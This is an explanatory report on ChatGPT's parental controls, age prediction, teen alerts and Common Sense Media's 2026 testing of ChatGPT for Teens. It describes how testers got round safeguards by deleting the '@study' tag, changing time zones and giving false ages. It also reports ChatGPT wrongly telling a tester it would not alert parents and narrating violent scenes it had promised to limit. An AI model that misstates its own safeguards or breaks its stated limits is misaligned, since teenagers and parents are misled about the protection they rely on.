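Age checks gave children little protection in this period. Torney told senators that his organization's tests of various platforms had repeatedly shown that determined children could get past age checks in minutes. Figueira et al. (2026) audited chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that the chatbots could estimate a user's age, but none blocked the users it had identified as children. OpenAI had announced its own age estimation by then, but had not said whether it would apply to children under 13.

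The controls still protect teenagers who accepted the link willingly or who don't bother to open a second account. A teenager in a crisis may not be thinking about alerts, and so may not try to avoid them. None of the three tests observed real families, so the number of teenagers who avoid the controls is unknown.

### How many families have linked accounts

OpenAI has not published the number of linked accounts. In April 2026, its representatives described "good engagement from families" to members of European online-safety organizations, according to *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), notes by the EU online-safety program Better Internet for Kids. The notes contain no figure and add that OpenAI was keen to reach more parents. Four months later, Common Sense Media still listed the number among the things it did not know.

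Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for a safer internet for children, expected few parents to use the controls. He told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use oversight tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find.

Other surveys allow a rough guess at how many teenagers the controls cover. Torney told the Senate in September 2025 that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew. A parent who doesn't know is unlikely to link accounts. If half of the parents who knew linked accounts, roughly the rate FOSI's survey found for other parental controls, the controls would cover about 19% of teenage users.

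That guess could be too low or too high. Parents who know that their child uses a chatbot may be more attentive than average, and so more likely to link accounts. But linking also requires the parent to have a ChatGPT account and the teenager to agree. Many other controls require neither. If the guess is about right, even a perfect detector with instant review would alert the parents of only one in five teenagers at risk, and fewer if the teenagers in most danger are the least willing to link accounts.

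## How the controls were expanded and tested again (2026)

In 2026, OpenAI began to protect teenagers whose parents had never linked an account, and it added more settings and kinds of alert for parents who had. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the largest of these changes, and in October it urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it was safe.

### Age prediction

On January 20, OpenAI began rolling out a system for identifying users under 18, which it had promised the previous September. The system estimates age from how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses.

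ChatGPT limits the same kinds of content as it does on a linked account when the system estimates that a user is under 18, or when OpenAI is unsure of their age. An adult mistaken for a teenager can lift these limits by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Some adults soon had to do this, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported their complaints that proving their age invaded their privacy.

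Complaints reveal only cases where the system mistakes an adult for a minor, because a 14-year-old it takes for an adult has no reason to object. OpenAI has not published how often the system makes either mistake, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out to Engadget in August.

Parents can also lose their controls and alerts if OpenAI wrongly concludes that a linked teenager has turned 18. OpenAI tells both the parent and the teenager when this happens. Only the teenager can correct the error, by verifying their age, and the family may then have to link the accounts again, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

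### New alerts and ChatGPT for Teens

In July, OpenAI began telling linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). Unlike a self-harm alert, this notice follows a penalty. Parents could also make new chats start in Study mode, a tutoring feature that offers hints and questions instead of answers. In the same post, OpenAI said it had joined the Family Online Safety Institute.

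ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18. It runs within ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI applies it automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. In Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said such tools "need to be by default safe." The launch added reminders about homework, warnings before some image uploads and stricter rules for the chatbot's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

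OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders the same day, but Common Sense Media found that they did not start until September 10, three weeks later. Until then, parents who had read the announcement could have been relying on alerts that were not yet available.

The current help page on parental controls lists eleven settings, five more than at launch. Two of the new settings concern study, and the other three cover connections to health data, internet access for code that ChatGPT runs, and a browser that ChatGPT can operate by itself. The study settings are off by default, and the other three are on. Parents can now change some settings by asking ChatGPT, though not study hours or quiet hours.

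| Feature | Without a linked parent | With a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On, and the teenager cannot turn it off | On, but the parent may be able to turn it off |
| Break and homework reminders | Included | Included |
| Study hours and quiet hours | The teenager can set them | The parent can set them |
| Model training | On unless the teenager opts out | On unless the parent opts out |
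| Alerts about self-harm, disordered eating or a ban over violence | None | On |

The August launch therefore partly addressed the complaint that the controls did nothing for children with inattentive parents. These children now get the content limits, but OpenAI still has no adult to alert when one of them is in danger. The company did not tell Engadget what, if anything, it would do after flagging messages about an eating disorder from a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's.

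### Experts' doubts about the one-hour goal

Jonas told Engadget that OpenAI aimed to alert parents within an hour of a worrying prompt, even with human review. This was the first public time limit for the alerts, and child-safety experts doubted that OpenAI could meet it. Josh Golin of Fairplay wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Torney questioned the software that chooses what reviewers see. He added that teenagers in different countries talk about distress in different ways, so reviewers would need to understand many cultures.

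The workload alone does not make the goal impossible. In the earlier illustration, a million linked teenagers produced about 11,300 flags a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 945 hours, or 24 people working full time. But OpenAI would need more staff to cover the whole night and many languages, and a less accurate detector would multiply the work.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the new alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on their parents, though she acknowledged that some parents contribute to the problem. Golin thought OpenAI should have tested the alerts on a small group first, to see whether they flag the right conversations and whether they leave teenagers better off. OpenAI has published no such trial.

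### No alerts from new accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute published the largest outside test of the controls, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, on October 7. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted. The institute's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after.

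The nonprofit rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, up from an overall rating of "High Risk" a year earlier. In between, it had merged its general test with its mental-health test, on which ChatGPT had already received the worst rating, so the change is not evidence that the product became more dangerous.

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers:

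- a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who becomes suicidal after a breakup
- a 13-year-old with depression and a long history of self-injury
- a 17-year-old who is restricting food after earlier residential treatment
- a 16-year-old who hides frequent purging from her family

The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures. No parent received an alert.

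The 14-year-old might have been safer without an alert, since it could have gone to the father she feared. But OpenAI's help page mentions no exception for such homes, so there is no reason to think its reviewers withheld an alert to protect her.

OpenAI gave another explanation when it reviewed a draft of the assessment, telling Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The nonprofit checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others had not, but it stood by its conclusions. In a public statement carried by ABC News, OpenAI said "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active.

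The experiment is stronger evidence the more accounts had passed three hours, but neither side has published that number. If there were six, a system that caught 40% of such conversations would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. If there were two, a system that caught half would have had a 25% chance of missing both.

An OpenAI representative said the wait comes from identity checks that keep a teenager from being linked to the wrong adult, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The representative described it as a delay in linking and said the process is often much faster. But the testers had linked their accounts before they began, and OpenAI tells parents on its help page that the wait comes after linking. A parent who links accounts after a scare may believe that the alerts are working when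 they are not. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after Common Sense Media's tests.

### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

Common Sense Media's longer tests ran for weeks, so the linking delay cannot explain their results. Testers used one linked account before the August launch and another after it, both registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

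| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Time to alert | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Because only these heavily used accounts produced alerts, Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had spent months using ChatGPT for homework and then disclosed a crisis for the first time might be no better protected than one with a new account.

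The second round of testing began on August 25, and a test on August 28 triggered the self-harm alert, so the account had at most three days of history unless it had been used earlier. A test on September 11 triggered the eating-disorder alert, one day after OpenAI switched that feature on. Both alerts arrived soon after testers raised the subject, which suggests that the messages themselves mattered.

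The number of prompts might also explain part of the difference. In the longer tests, testers received about one alert for every 200 prompts that called for a crisis resource. If every such prompt were equally likely to cause an alert, a dozen new accounts sending 30 each would receive no alerts about one time in six. The new accounts' messages were probably more explicit than the average prompt in the longer tests, which weakens this explanation. But the accounts also differed in other ways. The new ones were free, while the ones that produced alerts were on paid plans.

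Account history remains a possible cause. To isolate it, testers would have to hold the same conversation on new and old accounts with the same plan, all linked for at least a day. Some of the old accounts would need to have been used only for harmless subjects, because those are the accounts relevant to the homework example.

### Why two alerts in 450 prompts is not a miss rate

Tech Times UK's headline reported two alerts in 450 prompts, but this does not mean that the alerts failed more than 99% of the time. For 199 of the prompts, ChatGPT did not need to offer even a crisis resource. For the other 251, the psychiatrists had judged what ChatGPT's answer should contain, not whether OpenAI should contact a parent. Some of these 251 concerned conditions such as psychosis and mania, which OpenAI does not list as reasons for an alert.

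One alert may also cover many messages. If OpenAI treats several days of messages about self-harm as one episode, and messages about disordered eating as another, it alerted the parent to both. But if each conversation should count separately, it missed a great many. Calculating the true miss rate requires a count of the episodes that deserved an alert, and no one has published that count.

The alerts had clearer faults. Neither of the two later alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more when the testers kept discussing the same subjects. A parent who had talked to their child after the first alert might take the silence to mean that the danger had passed. ChatGPT also told one tester that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were turned on for that account, which could mislead a teenager deciding what to confide.

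Both later alerts came much faster than the two before the launch, and without the delays of a day or more that the nonprofit had found in 2025. This is encouraging, but two alerts in each period are too few to show much about the usual wait. Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT with mental-health apps made for teenagers, which phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps serve far fewer people, but they show that a quicker response is possible.

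### Quiet hours, study hours and false ages

Quiet hours mostly worked. ChatGPT shut down at the scheduled time, and the only way testers found around the block was to change the time zone on the teenager's device. OpenAI could fix this by using the parent's clock instead.

Study hours were much easier to get around. During the scheduled time, ChatGPT puts the tag "@study" in front of the teenager's messages. Testers deleted the tag once per chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. Even with the tag in place, a pop-up often offered to show the answer.

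In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI had confirmed it intends teenagers to be able to leave Study mode. The company had consulted education experts and teenagers and chosen a flexible design over a lock. According to the help page, study hours do not block access to ChatGPT. The feature therefore does what OpenAI describes, but a parent who sees "study hours" listed beside "quiet hours" could easily expect a stricter control.

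The reminders had little effect. With Study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of test runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so a teenager who often starts new chats might never see one.

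To test age prediction, testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and outside school hours, and discussed middle school, puberty and needing their parents' permission. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its answers, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to ChatGPT for Teens.

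OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks because it relies on several signals, and that users get some added protections in the meantime. The one-week test shows that a child who lies about their age when signing up can go at least that long without the full protections, even after admitting the lie, though the system might have acted later. Common Sense Media saw no sign of the interim protections either. In January, OpenAI said it would choose the safer experience when unsure of someone's age, and a user who says they are 13 seems to be such a case.

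### Roleplay and answers in a crisis

ChatGPT refused every request for sexual or romantic roleplay, both before and after the launch. This is the clearest success in the assessment, although the August changes cannot explain it. The testers left the "Reduce sensitive content" setting on, so they did not test what happens when a parent turns it off.

Other limits were less reliable. ChatGPT twice said it would limit a violent scene and then narrated the scene in the first person, which OpenAI's new rules forbid. It also played along when a tester, without asking for roleplay, spoke to it like a jealous partner. Its answers to questions about its own likes and feelings had barely changed since July. Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version was not acting very differently from the old one and that parents would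 have no way of noticing.

ChatGPT's answers to a teenager in a crisis matter most when no alert goes out. Testers compared its answers to the same 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, using linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The share of answers that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that offered any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%. For suicide and self-harm, hotline referrals fell from 88% to 77%.

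These differences may have causes other than ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Common Sense Media also did not measure how closely its raters agreed, which makes small changes such as the three-point drop hard to interpret. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the results may not hold in other countries or languages.

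OpenAI disputed the decline, telling Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. That could be true even if each answer had become less likely to include a hotline, because more teenagers may have been using ChatGPT or raising these subjects. To show that the rate had not fallen, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

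### Teenagers' data

Common Sense Privacy, a sister organization of the institute, reviewed more than 31 of OpenAI's policies. It found that teenagers get largely the same privacy protections as adults and that OpenAI trains on their conversations by default, as it does with adults' conversations. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but does not check for it when they sign up.

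Settings for personalized ads and marketing were on by default when testers created teen accounts, but the testers saw no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. OpenAI promises on its help page not to show ads on accounts it believes belong to teenagers, so a teenager it mistakes for an adult can still see them. The privacy reviewers found no such promise in OpenAI's legal documents, where it would be harder to abandon.

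According to Common Sense Media, a new California law will require OpenAI to turn off these advertising and marketing settings for teenagers in the state. Teenagers will not be able to turn them back on themselves, even if they unlink from their parents. Unlinking currently ends a parent's control over all the settings, so OpenAI will have to build at least some protections that remain after unlinking.
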